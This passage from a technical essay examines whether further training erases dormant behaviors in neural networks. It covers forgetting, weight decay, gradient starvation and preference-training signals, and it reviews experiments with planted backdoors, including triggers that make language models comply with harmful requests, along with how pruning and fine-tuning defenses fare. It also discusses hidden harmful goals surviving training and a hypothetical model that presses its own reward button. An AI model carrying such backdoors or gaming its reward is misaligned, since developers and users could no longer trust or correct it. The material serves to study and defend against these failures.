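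Larger networks and pretraining appear to reduce the erosion. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained image networks on about 14 million labeled pictures, then trained them to distinguish airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and after that dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. While learning the second group, a network with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first, and one with 86.7 million weights lost less than half a percent. In an earlier study of a similar task, a smaller network without countermeasures against forgetting lost close to 40%.

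Among pretrained networks, larger ones forgot less, but networks that started from random weights forgot about as much at every size. Ramasesh and colleagues also checked whether the pretrained networks forgot less because they were better at the first task. They cut those networks' fine-tuning short so that both kinds had equal accuracy on the first task when they started the second, and the pretrained ones still forgot less.

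Ramasesh and colleagues propose an explanation that fits the overlap formula. As pretrained networks get larger, their internal features for different classes of picture become more orthogonal (closer to right angles). For weights in a network's final layer, the gradient of an output is the list of features that reach that layer, so two inputs with orthogonal features have no overlap there. However, most of these experiments gave each task its own final layer, so the forgetting must have come through earlier layers, and Ramasesh and colleagues describe their account as a first step. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) collects other proposals. One is that pretrained weights lie in a flatter region of the loss, where moving them does less damage. The paper also cites a study that found that wide networks forget less than deep ones with the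 same number of weights.

If size and pretraining make old skills more durable, they should do the same for dormant behaviors that developers want to remove. Recent results on language models are less clear. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning of Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but all three lost substantial performance on earlier benchmarks when trained to high accuracy on the new task. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reviews the mixed evidence, including a finding that longer training can cancel the benefit of size, and notes that no theory yet explains it for networks used in practice.

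Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, tested a wider range of sizes. They trained models from the open Pythia family on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much the loss rose on English text and computer code. It rose by 0.66 in a model with 410 million weights and by only 0.10 in one with 12 billion. But all the models saw the same amount of Korean, so the larger ones had far fewer tokens per weight. In a 160-million-token run with different training settings, the 12-billion-weight model's loss had risen by 0.044 after 40 million tokens and by 0.076 at the end. Han and colleagues describe forgetting in large models as "deferred rather than absent".

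The type of training may matter as much as the size of the model. *RL's Razor* mainly claims that online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own fresh answers, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. To look for the cause, the paper measures gradient overlap by comparing each update on a new task with the gradient of the loss on a set of clothing pictures, to see whether the update would make the network worse at the pictures. Updates that changed the network's outputs on the new task more also caused more forgetting. By the same reasoning, safety training that only slightly changes a model's ordinary answers would do little to a dormant behavior.

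### Weight decay

Weight decay acts on weights even when their gradients are zero. With step size η and decay strength λ, a weight that gets no gradient is multiplied at each step by

1 − η × λ

and its half-life, the number of steps after which half of it remains, is about 0.693/(η × λ). With a step size of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.01, values in the range that developers use for fine-tuning, the half-life is about 6.9 million steps. A fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would leave 99.9% of the weight in place. With a step size of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, which are more typical of pretraining, the half-life is about 23,000 steps, and after 100,000 steps at a constant step size only 5% would be left.

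A behavior fades faster than the weights behind it because its signal passes through several of them in turn. Suppose the unwanted term in the small network is v·ReLU(u·x₂ − 0.5), with v = 3 and u = 1, and the threshold of 0.5 does not decay, since developers often exempt thresholds. On the trigger x₂ = 1, the term contributes 1.5. Once both weights have shrunk to 90% of their original size, it contributes 2.7 × 0.4 = 1.08. After one half-life, u is 0.5, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the behavior is gone, even though v is still 1.5.

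Some networks first memorize their training examples and only much later learn a general rule that also works on new ones, a delayed improvement called grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to competition between circuits under weight decay. Once a network answers every training example correctly, more confident answers still lower the loss, but they require larger weights, and weight decay shrinks all the weights. A circuit that produces confident answers from small weights is efficient, and training strengthens it relative to a less efficient one. The circuit for the general rule handles new examples without larger weights, whereas a memorizing circuit needs more weight for each example it stores. The general circuit is therefore more efficient above a critical number of training examples.

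Varma and colleagues predicted from this theory that the process could run backward, and confirmed this by experiment. A network that had learned the general rule went back to memorizing when they continued training it on a dataset much smaller than the critical size, and its accuracy on new examples fell from perfect to low. They argue that removing examples should be enough to cause this, without any new data. They also predict that the strength of the weight decay should affect only how quickly the network loses the rule, not how completely.

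This gives some support to Belrose's September 2023 claim that training strongly favors simple solutions. A circuit that never runs on training inputs doesn't affect the loss, so weight decay shrinks it unopposed, and the only question is how long that takes. The general rule in the experiments, by contrast, still ran on every remaining example but lost out to a more efficient competitor. A dormant circuit has no competitor to speed up its decline. A plotting circuit that reuses the model's ordinary planning ability wouldn't decline much, because training keeps restoring the shared weights.

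Judging by the half-lives, fine-tuning is usually too short for weight decay to matter much. Han and colleagues turned off weight decay in some of their Korean runs. Forgetting stayed essentially the same in a Qwen model with half a billion weights. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, it changed by no more than it did between repeated runs.

### How Adam enlarges small gradients

The rescaling that lets Adam react strongly to a rare trigger also enlarges gradients that are tiny but steady. Adam changes each weight by

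−η × m / (√s + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, s is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant, normally 0.00000001, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient keeps the same value g, then m is about g and √s is about the size of g, and the weight moves by nearly the full step size whether g is 0.5 or 0.000001. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the positive and negative values cancel in m but not in s, and the weight barely moves. Adam therefore responds mainly to how consistent a gradient is.

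In the earlier SiLU example with a sharp trigger detector, the gradient for v was too small to change the weight. Under Adam, v would move as fast as w. But the ordinary error in that example was only 0.00136, and w removes it by rising by that amount. In the same time, v falls by about as much, from 3 to 2.9986. The leaked gradient disappears along with the error, so v barely changes even under Adam.

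Next-word prediction always leaves some error, so a consistent gradient can persist. A language model calculates each token's score as the next word using a row of numbers called the token's output embedding. For a token with probability p, the gradient on its row is (p − 1) times the model's internal summary of the text so far if the token is the correct next word, and p times that summary otherwise. A token that never appears in the training data is never the correct answer, so every position in the text pushes its score down slightly. Adam turns these small, consistent pushes into nearly full-sized steps.

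Han and colleagues traced much of the forgetting in their Korean runs to this process. In five settings, they froze the output embeddings with the smallest gradients at their original values while the rest of the model trained. This removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the low-gradient part of the input embeddings, the separate table that represents tokens as they enter the model, made almost no difference to forgetting. A token's row in that table gets a gradient only when the token appears in the text, and 35% to 51% of the table's weights had received no gradient by the end of a run.

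Training can affect one dormant behavior unevenly across the two tables. Suppose the trigger is a rare password and the response is a rare word, and neither occurs in the fine-tuning data. The password's input row would change only through weight decay. The response word's output row would drift downward throughout training, and the drop in its score on the triggered prompt would depend on how much the model's internal summary of that prompt overlaps with its summaries of ordinary text. This drift affects good and bad uses of the word alike. It also lowers the scores of harmless rare words, which is why researchers study it as damage and try to prevent it.

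Han and colleagues raised ε to 0.0001 for the output embeddings alone, which makes Adam ignore such tiny gradients. This removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight settings they tried. In the eighth, the smallest model collapsed at its best learning rate. Their finding is less relevant to behaviors that use everyday vocabulary. After fine-tuning on English instructions, freezing the output embeddings removed only 2.7% and 0.3% of the forgetting in two Pythia models, and most of the forgetting came from the layers between the input and output embeddings.

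Adam also changes the effect of weight decay if developers implement decay as a penalty in the loss. Adam then enlarges the penalty's gradient along with the other gradients, so a weight with no other gradient shrinks by about one step size per step. With a step size of 0.00001, a weight of 0.1 would fall most of the way to zero in roughly 10,000 steps, compared with a half-life of 6.9 million steps. AdamW, which Han and colleagues used, avoids this by applying the decay separately.

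### Unused genes

Genes that only some of their carriers use are a close parallel to a behavior with a rare trigger. Van Dyken and Wade (2010), in *The Genetic Signature of Conditional Expression*, consider genes that every individual inherits but only a fraction expresses, or uses. Natural selection acts on such a gene only through that fraction, just as the average gradient on a rare trigger is scaled by how often the trigger appears. If a mutation reduces the offspring of individuals that express the gene by 1%, and one carrier in 10,000 expresses it, the average reduction is one in a million. In a population of a few tens of thousands, chance would easily outweigh so small an effect. Van Dyken and Wade show that, as a result, harmful mutations accumulate in these genes and beneficial ones spread less easily.

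Studies of a social microbe support the theory. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* found that genes the microbe uses only under some conditions vary more between individuals. The pattern also held for genes with no social role, which suggests that rare use is the cause. *Inferring Adaptive Codon Preference to Understand Sources of Selection* found weaker signs of selection in genes used only in the developmental stage of the microbe's life cycle, presumably because most generations never use them.

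The parallel fails when a part is never used at all. Genes mutate whether or not the organism needs them, and a gene decays if selection no longer removes the broken copies. Marshall, Raff and Raff (1994), in *Dollo's law and the death and resurrection of genes*, used measured mutation rates to estimate how quickly this happens. According to the summary of their result in *The Gastric Phenotype in the Cypriniform Loaches*, an organism is very unlikely to regain a lost form after more than 10 million years. Lost traits do sometimes return, and the review *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* says that this depends especially on how much time has passed and how large the change was.

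Tooth enamel is a well-documented case. *Molecular Decay of the Tooth Gene Enamelin (ENAM)* compared an enamel gene across mammals, some of which have lost their enamel or their teeth. All the living armadillos in the study had mutations that break the gene. *Molecular Tooth Decay*, a commentary on the study, gives the rate of protein-changing mutations relative to silent ones as 0.51 where the gene still worked and 1.02 where it no longer did. Chance alone would produce a ratio near 1, so the lower ratio means that selection was removing many harmful changes.

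An unreached weight, meaning one whose gradient is always zero, has no equivalent of mutation. Each step of gradient descent uses a random batch of examples, but that randomness affects a weight only through its gradient. Weight decay is the closest substitute, since it shrinks every weight while the gradient restores the useful ones.

### Extinguished responses in animals

An animal can stop showing a response without losing it. If a tone repeatedly comes before food, a rat learns to approach the food dispenser when it hears the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without food, the response fades, which is called extinction. The classic Rescorla-Wagner model adjusts the strength of the learned association in proportion to the animal's prediction error, much as gradient descent adjusts a weight. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, the model implies that extinction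 erases the association, and researchers now widely accept that this is wrong. The response can return after a delay, after the animal receives food without the tone, or after it goes back to the place where it first learned. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* reports that researchers have seen the last effect, called renewal, in rodents, pigeons and people, and concludes that animals must learn, at least in part, to hold back the response in a particular context.

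A similar error-correcting rule can produce renewal if the room and the tone both have weights. The predicted food is the sum of the weights for whatever is present, and every weight starts at 0. Training in room A raises the weights of the tone and room A equally, until each is 0.5 and the prediction is 1. When extinction begins in room B, the prediction is 0.5, all of it due to the tone. The rule splits the correction equally between the tone and room B, which leaves the tone at 0.25 and room B at −0.25. Back in room A, the prediction is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and in an unfamiliar room C it is 0.25. If extinction takes place in room A instead, the weights of the tone and room A both fall to 0, and the response doesn't return in room B.

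*Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* tested these three arrangements on rats that had learned to expect alcohol or sugar. The response returned reliably in the original room. In a new room, it returned in only some rats, and the effect approached statistical significance only with a larger sample. Rats that had learned and unlearned the response in the same room showed no renewal when they moved to another.

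The three-weight model matches only the ordering, and it is too simple in other ways. It predicts some response to room A even without the tone, but hours spent there without food would probably remove that response. It also can't explain why a response returns after a delay, since its weights, like those of a neural network, change only during training.

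## Gradient starvation: when a learned feature leaves no signal for the rest

In the three-weight model of renewal, the tone and the room share each correction because both are present when the prediction fails. The features of a neural network's input (properties that help predict the answer) share corrections in a similar way. If one feature quickly becomes a good predictor, little error remains for the network to learn to use the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

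### How the signal fades

Classifiers and language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. With two possible answers, p depends on the margin m, which is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

The loss falls with the margin at the rate 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct label. This rate is the signal from an example, and it drops from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller. Backpropagation multiplies the example's gradient for every weight by this number, including weights that could detect a feature the network has not yet learned to use.

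Suppose every training example contains a strong feature with value 3 and a weak feature with value 1, both pointing to the right answer. The margin is 3a + b, where the weights a and b start at 0. Gradient descent raises a three times as fast as b, so when the margin reaches 5, a is 1.5 and b is 0.5. An input that contains only the weak feature then has a margin of 0.5, and the network gives the right answer a probability of 62%. If the strong feature had been missing from training, b would have been 5 when the margin reached 5, and the probability would have been 99.3%.

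Longer training would help in principle, but for b to reach 5 while the strong feature is present, the margin has to reach 50, where the signal is about 2 × 10⁻²². With a fixed step size, reaching that margin takes more than 10¹⁹ times as long as reaching a margin of 5.

A feature can also starve because it is less common. Tachet des Combes and colleagues analyzed a small ReLU network in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only a share λ of them. Neither feature ever appears in the other class, so both are perfect evidence. If training stops once the network gives the common feature a probability of 1 − δ, an input with only the rarer feature gets a probability of at most

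1/(1 + e^(−λ·log((1 − δ)/δ)))

If the rarer feature appears in 10% of the examples and training stops at 99.99%, the limit is 72%. If it appears in 1%, the limit is 52%, little better than chance. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that the classes are easy to separate and that the network's units already distinguish them when training starts.

In the same paper, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained a standard deep network on them. It classified every altered test picture correctly but got only 43.2% of the original pictures right, which is worse than guessing. They conclude that the brightness feature starved the features for whiskers, edges and body shape. However, the original pictures also vary in brightness, so the result doesn't show whether the network never learned shapes or learned them too weakly to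 outweigh brightness.

### Two arrangements of the same points

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane, using two arrangements that differed by a slight shift. In one, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. In the other, the shift opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network reached almost zero loss using the horizontal position alone.

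Pezeshki and colleagues tried to recover the curved boundary by training longer, changing the architecture and switching to Adam. They also tried weight decay, dropout (which disables random units during training) and batch normalization (which rescales values inside the network). None of these worked. The straight boundary also ran very close to the points, so a small change to a point could move it across.

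Their theory uses Jacot and colleagues' simplified setting, where the overlap K stays constant during training. They split the training data into independent features, each with a strength, and say that feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. They prove that this happens under cross-entropy with weight decay when one of two features is stronger and the two are slightly coupled, meaning that they occur in some of the same examples. In a check with two data points, they held the second feature's strength at 2 and raised the first from 2 to 6, and the response to the first feature grew while the response to the second shrank. The definition refers to the end of training, so stopping too early can't explain the effect.

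### A remedy that leaves the shortcut in place

Once a network answers an example correctly, it can lower the loss further either by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. To discourage extra confidence, Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty proportional to the square of the network's output score. In their simplified theory, this penalty removes the coupling between features.

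Spectral decoupling also worked well on ordinary networks. One task was to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The color of each digit agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training examples, but in only 10% of the test examples. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. A network that was trained on gray images, and so could not rely on color, reached 73.0%.

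Another task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy on images altered to mislead the network rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, with no drop in accuracy on unaltered images.

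Part of this success came from tuning. In the colored-digit task, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings with access to the test conditions, and they present the result only as a test of how much control the method offers. In the hair task, they used a variant of the penalty with four separately tuned settings.

Pezeshki and colleagues also checked what the two digit networks had learned by erasing the digits and leaving only the misleading colors. Both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use color. The network with spectral decoupling was much less confident in color, so the digit's shape could outweigh it when both were present. The researchers consider this satisfactory because they object to the missing skill, not the shortcut. That is less reassuring if the shortcut is a harmful goal, because the goal would still guide the model whenever nothing outweighed it.

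Other loss functions have similar limits. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), gives a full-strength signal until the margin m reaches 1 and none after that. Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed that training with it reaches a given confidence much faster than training with cross-entropy. But in the example with a strong and a weak feature, training would stop with b at only 0.1. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on squared error are more robust because they avoid starvation, but in this example squared error with a target margin of 1 would also leave b at 0.1. Any loss that depends only on the margin, including one with the spectral decoupling penalty, keeps a at three times b, because every example contains the two features in the same proportion. The ratio can change only if some examples contain them in different proportions. The colored digits and the celebrity photographs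 included such examples, since color and gender sometimes pointed to the wrong label.

### How starvation differs from dormancy

Starvation shrinks ∂ℓ/∂f, the effect of the output on the loss, because the network already answers the training examples well. For a behavior that training never reaches, ∂f/∂θ, the effect of the weight on the output, vanishes instead. Starvation may therefore keep a network from learning a feature its developers wanted, whereas dormancy may leave an unwanted behavior uncorrected.

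Starved features and dormant behaviors also change under different conditions. A starved feature gets a signal again when training includes an example that the network answers badly and that the feature would help it answer. A dormant behavior can change only if an input contains its trigger, or if the behavior overlaps enough with weights that training is changing for other reasons. An experiment that demonstrates starvation is not evidence that hidden goals survive training, because the starved feature was never in the network.

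### Two goals that earn the same reward

The two effects can occur together when more than one goal fits the training signal. Pezeshki and colleagues retell a thought experiment about a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks every best move. A network can reach zero loss by learning to play chess or by learning to follow the arrows, and it typically learns to follow the arrows because that is simpler. It then makes no mistakes on the book, so training no longer pushes it to learn chess.

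Marks's thumbs-up button example has the same structure, since valuing the button and valuing the raters' happiness earn the same reward. Suppose the model learns to seek the button first and soon gives approved answers almost every time. The error is then small, so the gradient does little to make the model care about the raters or stop caring about the button. Gradient starvation would explain why the model lacks the better goal. If the model later found a way to press the button itself and did so, that would be a dormant behavior, which training had not corrected because no training input had offered that choice.

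This is an argument against Belrose and Pope's last claim, that developers can shape an AI's goals precisely, but starvation can also work in the developers' favor. If a model first learns to care about the raters, a later tendency to seek the button gets just as little signal. Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation is useful when the dominant feature is the right one, since it keeps the network from fitting weaker, misleading patterns. The outcome therefore depends on which goal the model learns first, and the results above suggest that the stronger or more common feature has the advantage. If Byrnes is right that most of a chatbot's inclinations come from pretraining, much of this competition would happen before any rater is involved.

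The argument also depends on the two goals agreeing in almost every case. If the strong feature in the earlier example points to the wrong answer and the weak one to the right answer, then with a at 1.5 and b at 0.5 the margin is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4. The signal is 0.98, as large as the signals from about 147 ordinary examples together, and it pushes a down and b up. A few cases in which the goals disagree can therefore have a large effect, if the raters judge them correctly.

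However, goals may not compete the way brightness and color do. A goal affects behavior through planning, and a model might pursue two goals at once or switch between them. The image experiments show competition between visual cues, so applying them to goals is an inference.

### Next-word prediction

Pretraining never brings the loss close to zero, because people can continue a sentence in many ways. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two open Qwen3 models to Cantonese in *CantoneseLLM v2*. After supervised fine-tuning, which also trains on next-word prediction, the loss on held-out text had leveled off at about 0.75 for the smaller model and 0.69 for the larger, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one half for the correct token.

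The loss that remains in pretraining provides a signal for features that would improve the predictions, but not for redundant ones. Suppose that 70% of certain sentences continue with "yes" and 30% with "no", and that the model already predicts these frequencies. Each "yes" pushes the score for "yes" up by 0.3 and each "no" pushes it down by 0.7, so the average push is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. A second feature that carries the same information gets no consistent signal, although the loss stays well above zero. Pretraining is thus much less prone to starvation than a task that the network can solve completely, but it can still leave one of two equivalent features unlearned.

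*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies the term gradient starvation to language models in a looser sense. It argues that common phrases and routine grammar far outnumber the few tokens on which an answer depends, and that they use up the fine-tuning before the model learns the rest. This is mainly competition for a limited number of training steps, because a well-learned common phrase has a small gradient of its own and does not shrink the error on a different token.

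### Preference training

Training on comparisons between answers can saturate more completely. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and train the model to make the chosen one relatively more likely. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, compared with a fixed reference model. The loss falls with Δ at the rate

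β/(1 + e^(βΔ))

where β is a constant that the developers set. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) derives this factor and notes that it equals β/2 at the start, when the model and the reference are the same. Once βΔ reaches 5, the factor is about 75 times smaller, as in the two-answer classifier. It applies to the pair as a whole. *PairIT* (2026), which concerns models that design molecules, contrasts this with next-token training, where every changed token supplies its own signal.

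*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured the factor on held-out pairs from two public preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. The table shows how much the factor fell over the first 4,500 training examples of standard DPO.

| Model | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 43.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 46.9% | 67.6% |
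| Qwen1.5, 7 billion weights | 16.2% | 21.2% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 3.7% | 5.0% |

The small models lost about half their signal early in training, while LLaMA kept at least 95%. Training continued for five or six passes through the data, so the signal may have fallen further. Still, the 7-billion-weight results are a reason not to assume that preference training soon stops correcting large models.

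The training signal can fade even as the model becomes less likely to give the chosen answers. In the Pythia model on Anthropic-HH, Mouiche and Bahi found that DPO lowered the log-probability of the rejected answers by 26.35 and that of the chosen answers by 11.90. The widening gap between them shrank the factor for both answers. Their remedy weakens the push against rejected answers that are already very improbable, and it slowed the loss of signal in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

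Preference pairs can also differ in a feature that is very easy to learn, as they did in the Cantonese project. After fine-tuning, the smaller model often skipped its written reasoning, so Cheng and colleagues built preference pairs to restore it. At least half of the rejected answers had no reasoning, while the median chosen answer had 632 tokens of it. A model could rank many of the pairs correctly from the presence of reasoning alone, and once it ranks a pair by a wide margin, that pair gives little further training signal.

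The selection rule also required every chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one and gave no credit for following instructions. The benchmark told the models to reply with only the letter of an option, and the share of replies that did so fell from 70% before DPO to 10% after it. The preference data clearly taught the models an unwanted feature, longer replies, but this is not starvation, because nothing in the data rewarded following the format.

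DPO weakens one part of the two-goal argument. Because Δ measures change since the start of training, every pair begins with the same signal, even if the model already preferred the chosen answer. Developers can also train in rounds, using the latest model as the new reference each time. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) does this and notes that every pair then starts again from zero. A new round restores the signal's size but can't separate two goals that rank every pair the same way.

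Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly keep a large signal. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that pairs with large margins get exponentially small weights, so the hard pairs dominate the update, and *CompassDPO* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the hard pairs are a small minority. This helps if the hard pairs are the ones that a good goal and a bad goal would rank differently, but does harm if raters mislabeled them.

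Many developers train a separate reward model on such comparisons to score answers in reinforcement learning. The reward model's training signal also disappears once the gap between its two scores is wide enough, as *APLOT* (2025) explains. If polished prose is enough to tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones, the reward model may learn little about accuracy, and reinforcement learning would then pass that weakness on to the language model.

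Reinforcement learning can also lose its signal directly. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each prompt several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers pass or all fail, there is no difference to learn from. For pass-or-fail rewards, *BALTO* (2026) derives an expected gradient with a factor of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that pass. The factor is 0.5 when half of them pass and about 0.1 when 99% do.

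*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a run that logged 800 groups of four answers. All four answers failed in 54.75% of the groups and all four passed in 14.5%, so about 69% of the groups gave no signal. Most of these groups had prompts that were too hard, which is a different problem from the competition between features that Tachet des Combes and colleagues described. Only the groups in which all four answers passed fit the claim that a model already giving approved answers gets little further correction.

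Starvation may work differently in a large pretrained model, which probably already represents both accuracy and polish because it needs both to predict text. Preference training then has to strengthen the influence of one or the other on the model's answers, which may take far fewer steps than building a new feature. The two-layer network of Pezeshki and colleagues, by contrast, had to learn the vertical position from scratch. Their theorem covers two features in a simplified network, and the DPO measurements track the size of the signal but don't identify which features a model learned from it. Testing the two-goal argument directly would require training a language model on rewards that fit both goals, then giving it prompts where the goals conflict.

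## Planted backdoors after retraining on clean data

It is hard to test whether training removes dormant behaviors from an ordinary model, because nobody knows in advance which ones it has or which inputs trigger them. With a backdoor, both are known because someone planted the behavior and its trigger. An experimenter can measure the backdoor success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behavior. The experimenter then trains the network further on clean data, which contain no triggers, and measures the rate again. If gradient descent had no effect on behaviors the training data don't trigger, the rate would stay the same. If training reliably removed unwanted circuitry, as Belrose and Pope expect, the rate would fall to zero.

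The experimenter can also confirm that the behavior is dormant to begin with. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports such a check on two language models that write by filling in masked words. In eight settings, the planted behavior appeared on 87% to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, it appeared on 0% to 4% of the same prompts in seven settings. In the eighth, the planted behavior was compliance with harmful requests, and the model already complied with 18% of them for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. A behavior that often appeared without the trigger would be a poor test of dormancy, because training on clean data would correct it directly.

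### Neurons that only the trigger activates

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, used dormancy to find and remove backdoors. They reproduced three published ones. A particular pair of sunglasses made a face recognition network identify any wearer as one chosen person. A noise pattern made a network that recognizes spoken digits report the next digit up. A sticky note made a traffic sign detector mistake the sign for another kind. The sunglasses and the sticky note worked at least 98% of the time and the noise pattern 77% of the time. The face, speech and traffic sign networks were 98%, 99% and 85% accurate on clean inputs.

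An earlier study had found that triggered images activate neurons that stay silent on clean ones. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in the face and speech networks, and inferred that the backdoor had taken over spare capacity. This suggested why fine-tuning on clean data might fail. Because these networks use ReLU gates, neurons that stay silent on clean data would keep their weights, like the unreached weight v in the small network described earlier.

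To find the backdoor without knowing the trigger, Liu and colleagues ran each network on clean data and recorded the average activation of every neuron in its last convolutional layer, which detects the same patterns all over the input. They then pruned the layer, deleting neurons one by one from the least active up. The first neurons they deleted responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changed. The next ones responded only to triggered inputs, and deleting them made the backdoor's success rate fall sharply while clean accuracy held steady. This happened after they had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer. Further pruning began to remove neurons that the ordinary task needed.

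A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the backdoor's success rate, so needs another signal for when to stop pruning. Liu and colleagues stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. By then, pruning had cut the success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

Fine-tuning without pruning gave less uniform results. It reduced the success rate of the traffic sign backdoor from 99% to 92% and that of the speech backdoor from 77% to 44%, but it removed the face backdoor completely. The silent-neuron explanation fits the traffic sign result well but does not account for the face result. Fine-tuning probably removed the face backdoor by changing earlier layers that feed the silent neurons or later layers that combine their output with that of other neurons.

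### Backdoors that share neurons with ordinary work

Liu and colleagues also built versions of the three networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. This is possible because a triggered input can still differ from a clean one in how strongly it activates those neurons.

Pruning stopped working on these networks. The face network's clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time its backdoor disappeared. In the speech network, pruning could still lower the backdoor's success rate to 13%, but clean accuracy dropped by 55%.

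Fine-tuning, however, could now change the neurons involved in the backdoor, because clean data activated them too. The table shows the backdoor success rate before any defense, after fine-tuning alone, and after pruning followed by fine-tuning, the combination Liu and colleagues recommend.

| Network | Neurons used by the backdoor | No defense | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
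| Faces | Mostly silent on clean data | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared with clean data | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Mostly silent on clean data | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Speech | Shared with clean data | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Mostly silent on clean data | 99% | 92% | 29% |
| Traffic signs | Shared with clean data | 90% | 42% | 37% |

In the traffic sign network, sharing neurons made the backdoor far more vulnerable to fine-tuning. In the speech network, fine-tuning was slightly less effective against the shared backdoor than against the separate one. Shared weights thus let ordinary training change a dormant behavior, but the change may be small. The formula for overlapping gradients implies the same, because a network that already handles clean data well makes few errors for training to correct.

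The traffic sign figures in the last column look worse partly because Liu and colleagues counted every misread sign with a sticky note as a success, since that backdoor had no particular target.

Liu and colleagues also proposed adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must erase any backdoor, because in the limit this is the same as retraining from random weights, but they did not measure how much is needed. The noise would disturb silent neurons that nothing else changes, much as mutation disturbs unused genes.

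All three networks were convolutional with ReLU gates, and Liu and colleagues warned that their defense might not carry over to other designs. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) later tested 16 defenses against eight kinds of backdoor, running 122,236 experiments across three image datasets and four network designs. None of the newer pruning methods had a better median result than the 2018 method. Only two newer fine-tuning methods improved on plain fine-tuning overall, and both lost more accuracy on clean images. Results for most methods varied widely across settings.

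The survey includes evidence for and against the idea that backdoors occupy separate neurons. Two of the studies it covers found plain fine-tuning ineffective at removing backdoors, and one of these found that the size of the final layer's weights hardly changed. But in another study, most of the network's filters (the pattern detectors in convolutional layers) responded at least slightly to the trigger, and they did not fall into two distinct groups. A backdoor may therefore be spread across many filters, some inactive and some in regular use.

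Dunnett and colleagues also checked whether the repaired networks classified triggered images correctly, since a network can stop giving the planted answer and still give a wrong one. Even the two best methods did poorly on this measure. Clean data contain no triggered images, so retraining on them does not directly teach the network the right answer for one. An attack success rate near zero is therefore good evidence that the planted behavior is gone, but much weaker evidence that the network ignores the trigger.

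### Cutting a small circuit out of a language model

Most current language models have smooth gates, so few of their neurons are exactly silent, and ranking neurons by activity is a less promising way to find a backdoor. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used gradient descent for the search instead. The researchers planted three backdoors in versions of two open models with about 8 billion weights each, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. When triggered, one backdoor made the model refuse requests and another made it comply with harmful ones. The third made it misclassify news articles rewritten in the style of poetry.

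Yu and colleagues then attached an on-off switch to every neuron and trained only the switches, on about 100 examples. The loss penalized abnormal behavior, with or without the trigger, and the number of neurons switched off. In the Llama model with the refusal backdoor, switching off 0.42% of the neurons reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%. On questions from a different dataset, the rate fell to 0.4%. The model's score on a grade-school math test fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%.

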